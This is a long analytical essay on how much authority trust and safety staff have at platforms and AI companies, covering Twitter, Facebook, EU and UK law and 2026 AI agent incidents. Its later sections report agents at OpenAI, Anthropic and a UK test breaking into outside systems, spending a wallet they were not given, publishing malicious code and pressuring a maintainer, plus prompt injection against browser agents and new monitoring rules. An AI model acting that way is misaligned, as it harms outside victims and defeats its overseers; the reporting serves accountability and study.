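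Three employees told The Washington Post anonymously that managers dismissed people who suggested slowing down, or excluded them from meetings. One recalled at least five meetings at which somebody raised the lack of moderation. Twitter was under pressure from Clubhouse, a rival audio app, and from investors who wanted faster product development. It had expanded the Spaces team from about a dozen people to more than 100.

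Within months, Taliban supporters and white nationalists were hosting rooms with hundreds of listeners, and Twitter's software recommended some of these rooms to more users because they were popular. Viviana Wiewall, a Twitter spokeswoman, blamed the recommendations on a bug that the company had addressed. She said safety had been a priority from the beginning, and that Twitter searched room titles for slurs, relied on users' reports and had created a separate team to moderate audio after a report. She did not comment on the claims about how managers treated staff.

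These employees had a good argument but only the weakest grade of authority, and some seem to have lost even that when managers stopped inviting them. With the power to set conditions, they could have made Spaces safer without a veto, by requiring Twitter to save recordings, staff an audio team, and recommend only rooms that a moderator had checked. Twitter did the first two anyway, at least one of them after the launch. Refusing to launch until software could understand live speech might have delayed Spaces for years, and its users included dissidents in Hong Kong and Iran. Launching quickly doesn't seem to have brought lasting commercial gains, since listeners fell from over 1.5 million in May to under a million in July.

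Birdwatch, a Twitter fact-checking program in which invited users add notes to tweets, is another example besides Spaces. According to The Washington Post's *Twitter can't afford to be one of the world's most influential websites* (2022), experts inside Twitter warned that conspiracy theorists could exploit the program, and managers did not act on the warnings. The night before the launch, staff discovered that they had accidentally admitted a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

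### Twitter Blue, and an order the new owner disliked

Twitter accepted a stricter order in May 2022, after the FTC alleged that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security. Twitter paid $150 million and had to run a comprehensive privacy and security program, modeled on one the FTC had first imposed on Facebook. Elon Musk bought the company five months later.

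In November 2022 Musk launched a version of Twitter Blue that sold subscribers the blue check mark, which had previously shown that Twitter had verified an account. Lea Kissner, then the head of information security, and other leaders warned that criminals would use the checks to impersonate people, according to sworn testimony from former executives cited in *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* (Swift, 2024). Impersonators soon appeared, including a fake George W. Bush. According to a government filing that Fortune (2023) describes, Kissner testified that Musk's orders left no time for the usual security and privacy review.

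This was worse than Spaces in one respect, because Twitter had a review process that covered at least part of the risk but skipped the review. It is less clear whether that violated the order, which gave Twitter 180 days to set up its new program. The deadline fell in late November, after the first wave of impersonations. The company, now called X, says it has never violated the order.

Twitter was also losing the staff behind the process. Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, testified that after the layoffs nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy program's controls. Fortune (2022) reports that a Twitter lawyer told colleagues the company would ask engineers to certify their own compliance with the FTC's requirements, and warned that this would put a "huge amount of personal, professional and legal risk" on them. Meta adopted a planned and much better-resourced form of self-verification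 two and a half years later, but it raises a similar problem, since the engineer has to certify that the work complies while the employer wants it released.

The remaining staff did win one argument. Two of them testified that Musk wanted the journalist Bari Weiss to have full access to Twitter's systems for his "Twitter Files" project. Staff arranged what one called "a safer alternative," and she never got the accounts that would have let her see everything. They might have resisted anyway, but people who feared personal liability under a federal order had a strong reason to resist and an argument they could make to Musk's lawyers, while nobody who objected to Spaces had anything comparable.

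X first tried to end the order in 2023 and lost in court that November. Platformer's *The FTC takes aim at X* quotes the government's remark that X complained that "the FTC asked too many questions," not that the safeguards were unnecessary or unworkable. In May 2026 X asked the FTC itself to end the order. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) says that the people responsible for the old failures have left, other laws already require the same protections, and the order has diverted "close to $17 million to paperwork." It adds that an outside assessor found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025.

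Seventeen million dollars over four years is a little over $4 million a year, which is not much for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion. The petition's free speech argument is stronger. X says the FTC demanded documents about matters that had little to do with privacy, and an agency could abuse that power to punish a platform for what it publishes. The FTC (2026) took public comments until July 2, with a vote to follow. In a letter dated July 22, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) urged the agency to reject the petition, warning that otherwise any company could escape oversight by changing its name.

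### Duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers what the American orders leave out. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The provisions on *Large Platforms & Engines* require these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year, and also before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include illegal content, effects on elections, harm to minors, and threats to free expression and other fundamental rights. The companies must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit each year.

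Live audio rooms without moderators would be a good candidate for such an assessment. But the company first judges whether a new function is likely to have a "critical impact," and a hurried product team can usually find reasons to think it won't. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the listed risks as "broad and ambiguous," and that ambiguity gives the company more latitude in its judgment.

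The European Commission has enforced the duty at least once. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite's rewards program in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The program gave users points for activities such as watching videos. TikTok suspended it within days and in August agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently. This outcome did not depend on anyone inside the company persuading the growth team, but it came after the feature had reached users.

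Article 41 of the act requires each very large platform to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources to monitor whether the company obeys the act. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, adds that compliance officers need suitable qualifications and experience. Their duties include making sure the company identifies and reports its systemic risks and takes reasonable measures against them.

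The article, in the chapter on *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets the head of compliance raise concerns directly with the company's management body (its board or equivalent) and warn it of risks or violations, so a product executive can't block the objection. The company can't remove the head of compliance without the management body's prior approval.

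This amounts to a protected right to be heard. The management body keeps its own responsibilities and can launch despite the warning, though it would then have trouble telling a regulator that it didn't know. The protection against removal also depends on who sits on the body. Musk became Twitter's only director when he bought it, so requiring the board's approval would not have protected someone he wanted to remove. European subsidiaries often have their own boards, but the parent company usually appoints them. The FTC's order protects more strongly against removal because it gives Facebook's independent directors the vote.

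Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies more broadly than the European law, covering smaller companies and changes that are significant but not critical. Before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, a company must assess how it would affect users' risk of encountering illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the company must do the same for content harmful to children. Both laws require companies to assess risks and take protective measures, but not to get the regulator's permission to launch.

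American platforms face a different kind of pressure from the courts. The California verdict of March 2026 on addictive design did not create any duty to review features before launch, and the $6 million award equals about 15 minutes of revenue for Meta alone. But in each of the similar cases still pending, lawyers can ask what the company knew when it chose a design. A careful review might then be the company's best defense, but if managers ignored a warning in it, the plaintiff could use it as evidence against them. Companies could respond by heeding more warnings or by writing fewer down, though the FTC's order at least prevents them from leaving privacy risks unrecorded.

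### Is paperwork replacing safety work?

The American law professors Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that duties like these are changing the profession for the worse. They think the field is turning into compliance work, though it appears to be collapsing, and that paperwork has replaced the collaborations that used to push for safety. They base this on Citron's years of advising technology companies and Waldman's field research on how companies respond to law. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, quotes their worry that compliance staff look for ways to satisfy the law instead of ways to make a platform safer, which "lends itself to creative lawyering and avoidance."

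*The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller, 2024) reports that when YouTube removes a comment, it has to send EU regulators a report with more than a dozen required data points, and that platforms had filed over nine billion such reports by late 2024. An auditor told Keller that he would not ask whether a rule was right, only what process and data had led to it. A moderator at a smaller platform said that her team spends too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe." Another complained that even modest experiments now need a long internal process, which is a serious problem when spammers can change tactics overnight.

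Outsiders can't supervise a company whose decisions are inconsistent and unrecorded, and without supervision platforms "check their own homework," so Keller, a former Google lawyer, doesn't conclude that platforms should go back to working that way. She is more worried that governments will use these systems to suppress lawful speech and that their cost will favor companies that already have large teams.

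Jackson disagrees more directly with Citron and Waldman. He finds it strange to associate self-governance with good results in a year when Zuckerberg relaxed Meta's hate speech rules. He blames the recent harms on executives' "apparent lack of concern" rather than on compliance culture, and credits social pressure and the threat of regulation for many of the field's earlier achievements.

Part of the apparent shift toward compliance may be an effect of the layoffs. If 30 people in a department of 100 do work that the law requires, and executives cut the department to 50 but have to keep those 30, compliance rises from 30% of the staff to 60% even though nobody has moved into it. Former colleagues would see a department doing mostly paperwork, but the law would have saved those 30 jobs and would not have caused the cuts. Keller's moderators show that compliance also displaces other work, and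 this is probably worst at small platforms, where the same few people do both.

Meta's own change is a better test because the same executives faced different laws at the same time. According to the internal announcement that NPR saw, decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This suggests that legal duties persist after executives lose interest. It doesn't prove that a person still reviews every feature in Europe, or that European users are any safer.

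X is a harder case for both sides. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly because the blue check that Musk rushed out in 2022 let anyone buy a mark that seemed to show a verified identity. Checkstep, a vendor of moderation software, stresses that the fine was not about content decisions. The law was enforced despite the owner's indifference, but that took three years, and people were buying the checks throughout. X's favorable privacy assessment fits Citron and Waldman's view better. It covered two years in which the company had far fewer safety staff than before the takeover. The assessment could still be entirely accurate, because the order required a sound program for protecting data and didn't cover how much abuse users saw.

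On balance, the evidence suggests that a legal duty tends to preserve the procedure it names, sometimes in a thinner form, but gives little protection to safety work outside its scope. This is a narrower claim than "replaced by paperwork." Paperwork doesn't explain what happened with Spaces or the end of mandatory human integrity reviews in the United States. A July 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press is more pessimistic and expresses doubt that self-interest, market pressure or regulation can be relied on to make social media companies invest in safety.

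Citron and Waldman suggest a union that could negotiate job security for trust and safety workers, whom the law has mostly overlooked. Existing protections against removal cover a head of compliance in Europe and a few designated officers at Meta, but not a junior employee who stops being invited to meetings after raising the same problem at five of them.

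## How incidents are handled, and whether they bring lasting authority

Managers who ignored safety staff before a launch may ask them for advice every hour once something has gone badly wrong. In an emergency, the people who understand the abuse can often get engineering help and quick decisions that they couldn't get a month earlier. They may lose both when the emergency ends.

The evidence on Facebook's emergencies comes from the company's statements and from the documents Haugen leaked. The evidence on AI agent incidents comes mostly from developers' reports on their own failures. These reports are detailed, but the developers decide what counts as an incident.

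### The incident cycle

Large platforms tend to handle a crisis in six steps, with many variations:

1. Someone detects the problem, whether software, a moderator, a user or the police.
2. An employee on duty rates its severity, which determines how quickly others must respond and how senior they are.
3. The company forms a temporary command group from several departments. Its leader can usually give instructions to engineers who normally report to someone else.
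4. The group takes emergency measures, such as blocking copies of a video, slowing the spread of posts or switching off a feature.
5. The company gives a public account of what happened.
6. Staff review the incident and assign people to fix what failed.

A mistake in the second step can do a lot of damage, because after a low rating the command group never forms. Facebook in effect rated whole countries before elections. Nieman Lab quotes The Verge's description of a system in which Brazil, India and the United States got "war rooms" and continuous monitoring. Another 22 countries, two tiers down, got no war room. In the lowest tier, which covered most of the world, Facebook reviewed election material only if moderators escalated it, so a moderator had to notice a crisis there before anyone with the power to act would see it.

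### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. According to figures Facebook published over the following week, the broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and fewer than 200 people watched it live, none of whom reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views.

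Facebook's software missed the broadcast, which the company attributed to having too few examples of such events to train it on. The severity rating also failed, because Facebook prioritized reports about recent live videos only when the user selected suicide as the reason. This user had selected a different reason, so the report went through the ordinary procedure.

By then, someone on the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on another site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, including more than 1.2 million, or about 80%, that it blocked during upload. Close to 300,000 copies therefore appeared on Facebook at least briefly. The true share blocked was probably lower, because the total leaves out copies that Facebook never found. Platforms recognize known videos by their hashes, or digital fingerprints, but people kept re-editing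 this one, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 and used it to exchange hashes. The platforms' main joint response to Christchurch was to add a Content Incident Protocol, under which members alert each other to an attacker's video and quickly share the hashes of its copies. They first activated it in October 2019, after a gunman used Twitch to stream his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

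Platforms improved more at detecting violent streams than at controlling copies of them. In 2022, a gunman streamed his murder of ten people in Buffalo, New York. Twitch said it ended the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on another video site drew more than 3 million views.

Facebook also changed a product rule in May 2019 to suspend people from Facebook Live after a first serious violation. Both changes lasted, but neither gave safety staff a say over whether a company should offer live video. Two years later, Twitter launched Spaces despite its employees' objections.

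### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook's safety staff usually struggled to get their proposals launched, but before the 2020 US presidential election the company imposed dozens of restrictions to suppress hateful, violent and deceptive posts. Employees called them "break the glass" measures, after the sign on a fire alarm. Facebook rolled back many of the measures after November 6, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, another part of the Washington Post's reporting on the leaked documents.

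One former employee said "it was like we could take a victory lap." Exhausted staff went on leave or changed jobs, and in December 2020 Facebook disbanded Civic Integrity. Facebook had banned the main Stop the Steal group, which disputed the election result, but dozens of similar groups replaced it. An internal review later described their growth as "coordinated" and "meteoric." According to the review, as quoted by Nieman Lab, staff had looked at each group individually "rather than as a cohesive movement." Staff could remove a group only after its violations passed a threshold, and most of a group's posts broke no rule. When Facebook tried to reimpose the emergency measures on January 6, 2021, a crowd was already storming the Capitol.

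Facebook officials replied that they had planned exhaustively, had anticipated violence after the election, and had always expected the challenges to last until Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20. That expectation makes the rollback harder to defend, because Facebook began lifting the measures 75 days before the inauguration.

Facebook had a legitimate reason to lift the emergency measures at some point, since measures like these also reduce the reach of lawful political posts. No one can know whether keeping them would have prevented the riot. But Facebook could have set an end date of January 20 beforehand, or required the growth of such groups to fall below some limit first. Without a rule like this, whoever could declare the emergency over could also take away the safety team's additional powers. On the day of the riot, one employee wrote that rank-and-file workers had identified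 improvements but "have been actively held back."

At least one emergency measure outlasted the emergency. Facebook had stopped recommending political groups to American users before the 2020 election, and in January 2021 Zuckerberg said the company would keep doing so long term and extend the policy worldwide. Four years later, Meta announced that it would recommend more political content again.

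### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, several AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into outside organizations' systems. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a timeline in which OpenAI missed several chances to intervene.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, though the company had allowed neither. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. By July 11, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging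 Face announced an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI started an investigation on July 19. Investigators linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models the next day, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

The July 5 responders treated the crash as a fault in one service, much as Facebook's staff had judged each Stop the Steal group individually. In both cases, the people with the power to act didn't know the full situation.

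OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause for the upcoming Astra model was two weeks, according to an interview with chief executive Sam Altman quoted on the blog thezvi. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The company also introduced rules meant to outlast the pause. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Serious alerts page researchers and security engineers. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

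OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the company improved its monitors' ability to catch this type of behavior after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

It is also unclear how severe OpenAI considered the incident under its own risk policy. When Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had met the policy's "critical" standard, a spokesperson did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and said the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

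### Nineteen published cases

In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). At the same time, it introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

By October 16 the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two of the four as critical. In one of those two, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. An automated grader scoring the agent's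 work did not consistently mark this as a problem.

OpenAI says that in response to these incidents it has strengthened its security controls, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such activity. It also says it has improved how it grades behavior.

The most recent case on the list dates from October 6, so OpenAI published it within ten days. It is too early to tell from the list whether disclosure is getting much faster, because recent incidents appear on it only if OpenAI found them quickly. An October incident that takes three months to discover won't appear until January.

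### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance system Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, and the incident became a diplomatic problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. These records are better evidence than is available for the other agent cases, because OpenAI didn't choose what to include.

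OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 the team emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The prime minister's office heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last nine. The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI already knew that an agent had entered a government system, and its eventual warning went to the same inbox that any member of the public would use.

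OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. It apologized and said it "should have handled our response better," according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalize companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models.

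### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its report on July 30.

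In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. The July report described this as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and said it had wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's speed still seems preferable to OpenAI's 29 days of silence about the Medicare portal, because the affected organizations needed to know within days that someone had entered their systems, and the explanation of the model's motives could wait.

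While collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that the July search had missed. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Because the fourth incident was found while preparing records for an outsider to examine, it is a good argument for outside investigations even when a company's own search appears thorough.

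After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of this work resumed under stricter conditions. Software now blocks an agent that appears to be leaving its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test models without the usual safeguards must verify beforehand that each environment is isolated and tell the model explicitly what is off limits. Anthropic also added tests for the behavior seen in the incidents to its pre-release checks.

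### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account in early August.

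The one-hour response was fast, but the agents' actions had started on July 25, up to three days before the alarm. Facebook also took longer to find out about the Christchurch video than to act on it. Organizations tend to emphasize how quickly they acted after finding out, which is usually the more flattering figure.

AISI says it judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models but did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

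The table compares how long each incident went unnoticed.

| Incident (2026) | How it came to light | Time unnoticed | When outsiders heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July 11 | Security alert | 8 days | By July 21, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 19 | Review of old runs | Up to 54 days | September 10 | Information Age |
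| Claude models enter three organizations' systems, from April | Review of old runs | About 3 months for the earliest | July 27, though Anthropic could not reach one organization | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems, January | Preparation for METR's investigation | About 7 months | By September | Anthropic |
| Agents target outsiders in AISI's test, from July 25 | Security alert | Up to 3 days | Before AISI's report in early August | AISI |

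Live monitoring found incidents within days, while searches of old records took weeks or months. No victim in the table alerted the developer whose agent had broken in. Platforms can count on at least some users to complain, but an organization can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about.

### Why removal is a weaker remedy for agents

The harm from a post builds up as people see it. If 1,000 people see it every hour, removing it after two hours instead of ten prevents 8,000 views. A platform can therefore make up for a weak check before publication by responding quickly afterwards.

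An agent can do damage before anyone has time to stop it. In one of OpenAI's 19 cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it on June 26. OpenAI discovered this in September, but even discovering it within a minute might not have helped, because no bank can reverse a typical cryptocurrency payment. The malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the host removed it. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

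Removing a post doesn't always contain it, and some agent intrusions develop slowly enough to interrupt. Facebook could not take the Christchurch video back from people who had saved it. The agents in Hugging Face's systems spread from one server to dozens over several days, so OpenAI's 30-minute rule could have prevented much of the damage, though it would do little about a single unauthorized payment.

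Developers can make some actions easier to undo. Software could hold an agent's payments to new payees for 24 hours and keep a copy of anything the agent deletes. The payment delay would annoy users, and neither measure would help with stolen data, which nobody can reliably get back. For actions that remain irreversible, the company has to rely on checks made before the agent acts.

Those checks have to start earlier than a normal launch review, and somebody needs the authority to refuse a test as well as a launch. None of the agents in the table was a public product with its full safeguards. Some were in tests that help a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, and the testers had switched off safeguards to see what the model could do without them. OpenAI found that using the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure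 in one evaluation. This is reassuring for customers, but a review just before public release would have come too late for Hugging Face or Services Australia.

### New rules, but few new powers

So far, incidents have produced rules more often than they have given safety staff permanent power over launches. The protocol created after the Christchurch attack still lets platforms warn each other, but it doesn't govern each company's product decisions. Facebook's election measures changed its product more, but management withdrew most of them as soon as the immediate danger seemed over.

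OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closest to a new power because it lets the staff on duty delay an experiment without first persuading the people running it. The rule applies to research rather than product launches, and OpenAI presents the paging system behind it as a short-term step toward automatic shutdown. Control over restarts is just as important, since a security engineer who stops a run has very little authority if a research manager can resume it ten minutes later. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but does not name those people in its public summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on identifying, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, so at least some incident handling is now written policy. OpenAI cited the model's results in alignment tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so that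 decision is not clear evidence that the summer's incidents created a new power.

Temporary authority can leave permanent changes behind. In April 2026, before it knew of any break-ins, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Facebook had no comparable public test for when its emergency was over. The stricter access controls that Anthropic's engineers had built remained after they returned to their products. But the effort largely missed tests run by outside partners, where all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened.

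Outsiders may end up with the most durable powers, because a company can't withdraw them when its priorities change. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff, but initially for only eight weeks. Australia's regulator would be permanent if parliament creates it, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A duty to report incidents rapidly would have addressed the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia what it knew, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

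## Where agent security sits in AI companies, and how agent products were released

Rules written after an incident need somebody to apply them, and no single department at the large AI companies seems to own agent security. At least five kinds of team share it. For the bill-paying agent, they would divide the work roughly like this:

- Corporate security protects the company's own staff, computers and models, for example from someone trying to steal the model that runs the agent.
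- Product security looks for flaws in the product, such as a way for the agent to get out of its sandbox or read saved passwords.
- Model safety researchers train the model to ignore planted invoices and test whether it does.
- Misuse enforcement looks for customers who turn the agent on other people, perhaps by having it send the fake invoices, and closes their accounts.
- Trust and safety proper writes the rules for customers and handles reports and appeals.

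### A partial map of five companies

The table draws on the companies' own posts and papers and on who has spoken for them in public. These sources are better evidence of who does the work than of who makes the decisions. The entries for Google and Microsoft are based on what they had published by 2025, and either company may have reorganized since.

| Company | Securing agent products | Training and testing models | Misuse and rules for users |
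|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, explained the defenses of the Atlas browser | Safety chief Saachi Jain explained why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Investigators publish threat reports; trust and safety has had its own head since 2022 |
| Anthropic | The deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, describes reviews of agents used inside the company | Researchers publish results on prompt injection | A team called Safeguards writes usage policies and investigates abuse |
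| Google | Chrome's security team described the defenses of the browser's agent | Google DeepMind studies attacks on Gemini | The Threat Intelligence Group reports on hackers who use Gemini |
| Microsoft | The Security Response Center handles reports of flaws | An AI Red Team attacks products before release | The Digital Crimes Unit sues people who abuse its AI services |
| Meta | A product vice president explained the defenses of Muse | The same division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, trained the model | Integrity teams cover Facebook and Instagram; who does this for Muse is not public |

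None of the five companies appears to publish how many people work in each group, or whose view prevails when two groups disagree about a launch. Corporate and product security are hard to tell apart from outside, because a chief information security officer may speak for both.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of an agent review. When Anthropic's employees want to use a new agent, Clinton's team asks what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether the team can see what it does. These questions would also suit a product launch, but Clinton is describing agents that Anthropic uses, and he does not claim that the agents it sells must pass the same review.

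Customers also do part of the security work. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, a provider that runs an agent usually secures the service and keeps each customer's data separate. The customer still decides which accounts the agent may use and which actions need approval. A bank can give these decisions to its security department, but someone who pays $20 a month for a personal agent has to make them alone.

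### What came from platforms

Dave Willner's career is the clearest link between the two fields. He joined Facebook in 2008, became one of its first moderators and wrote much of its early rulebook. He later worked at Airbnb, then became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in early 2022. He left in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, saying he wanted more time with his family. Ben Nimmo, who had led Meta's global threat intelligence work, joined OpenAI's investigators in 2024.

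People who moved from platform trust and safety teams to AI companies brought their methods with them. Like a platform's community standards, an AI company's usage policy tells customers what they may not do and warns that they could lose their accounts. Facebook had published regular reports on the propaganda networks it removed, and AI companies adopted the format. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups.

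These methods suit misuse much better than hijacking. A ban works when the customer is the offender, but when a planted invoice hijacks a bill-paying agent, the customer is the victim and the attacker may never have had an account. Trust and safety's work against phishing and stolen accounts is more useful here, because there too the person behind the bad activity isn't the account's owner.

AI companies may also see less of what goes wrong than platforms do. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers called Private Safety Processing, in which software checks requests for abuse while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. This improves privacy, and many businesses would insist on it. But platform investigators find organized groups by connecting similar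 incidents, and an investigator who sees only category and severity can't easily connect one customer's alert with another's.

### Anthropic's Chrome agent

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that reads web pages and acts on them, to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan. Everyone else could join a waitlist. VentureBeat contrasted this cautious release with those of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had already released similar systems to broader groups.

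When Anthropic launched its Claude extension for Chrome, it disclosed that planted instructions still worked in 11.2% of its tests, about half the rate before it added defenses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*, the company blocked financial, adult and piracy sites by default, and the agent asked permission before risky actions such as sharing personal data. Blocking financial sites was stricter than asking permission and withheld one of the product's most dangerous uses. A subscriber who kept the default settings couldn't have the agent pay a bill through a bank's website.

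Three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It writes that its progress against prompt injection "informed our decision to expand." This is the only one of the four releases discussed here where the company publicly tied a wider launch to security results. But "informed" is vague, and Anthropic does not appear to have said beforehand what attack success rate would have kept the pilot closed.

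A pilot of 1,000 people can find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 100, about ten people in the pilot will run into it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance that anyone in the pilot will run into it is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or less than 10%, but the same fault would affect 1,000 people in a product with 10 million users. Small pilots also attract few criminals, since an attack with only 1,000 possible victims is hardly worth writing, so hired testers have to attack the agent instead.

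### OpenAI's Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Mac computers in October 2025. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types on the user's behalf, was available only as a preview for paying subscribers, but the release was still far larger than Anthropic's pilot.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, complained that OpenAI said very little about it in the launch post and mostly referred readers to a July document on an earlier agent. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, gave a much fuller answer on social media the day after the launch. He wrote that OpenAI had attacked the product in tests, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect them, but that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He therefore knew the problem was unsolved when the product launched, but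 whether he had asked for a delay, or could have ordered one, is not public.

The Decoder described two restrictions in Atlas. In logged-out mode, the agent can't use the accounts the user is signed in to. In watch mode, the user has to supervise the agent on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode is the stronger protection because it removes access to private data, one part of the "lethal trifecta," so a hijacked agent has little to steal. But users had to choose it, and many may not have. Very few teenagers turned on Instagram's break reminder before Instagram turned it on for them. Watch mode depends on users paying attention to the agent's work, even though people use agents so that they don't have to do that.

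Within two months, according to Fortune (2025), several researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned in published research that every AI browser was vulnerable.

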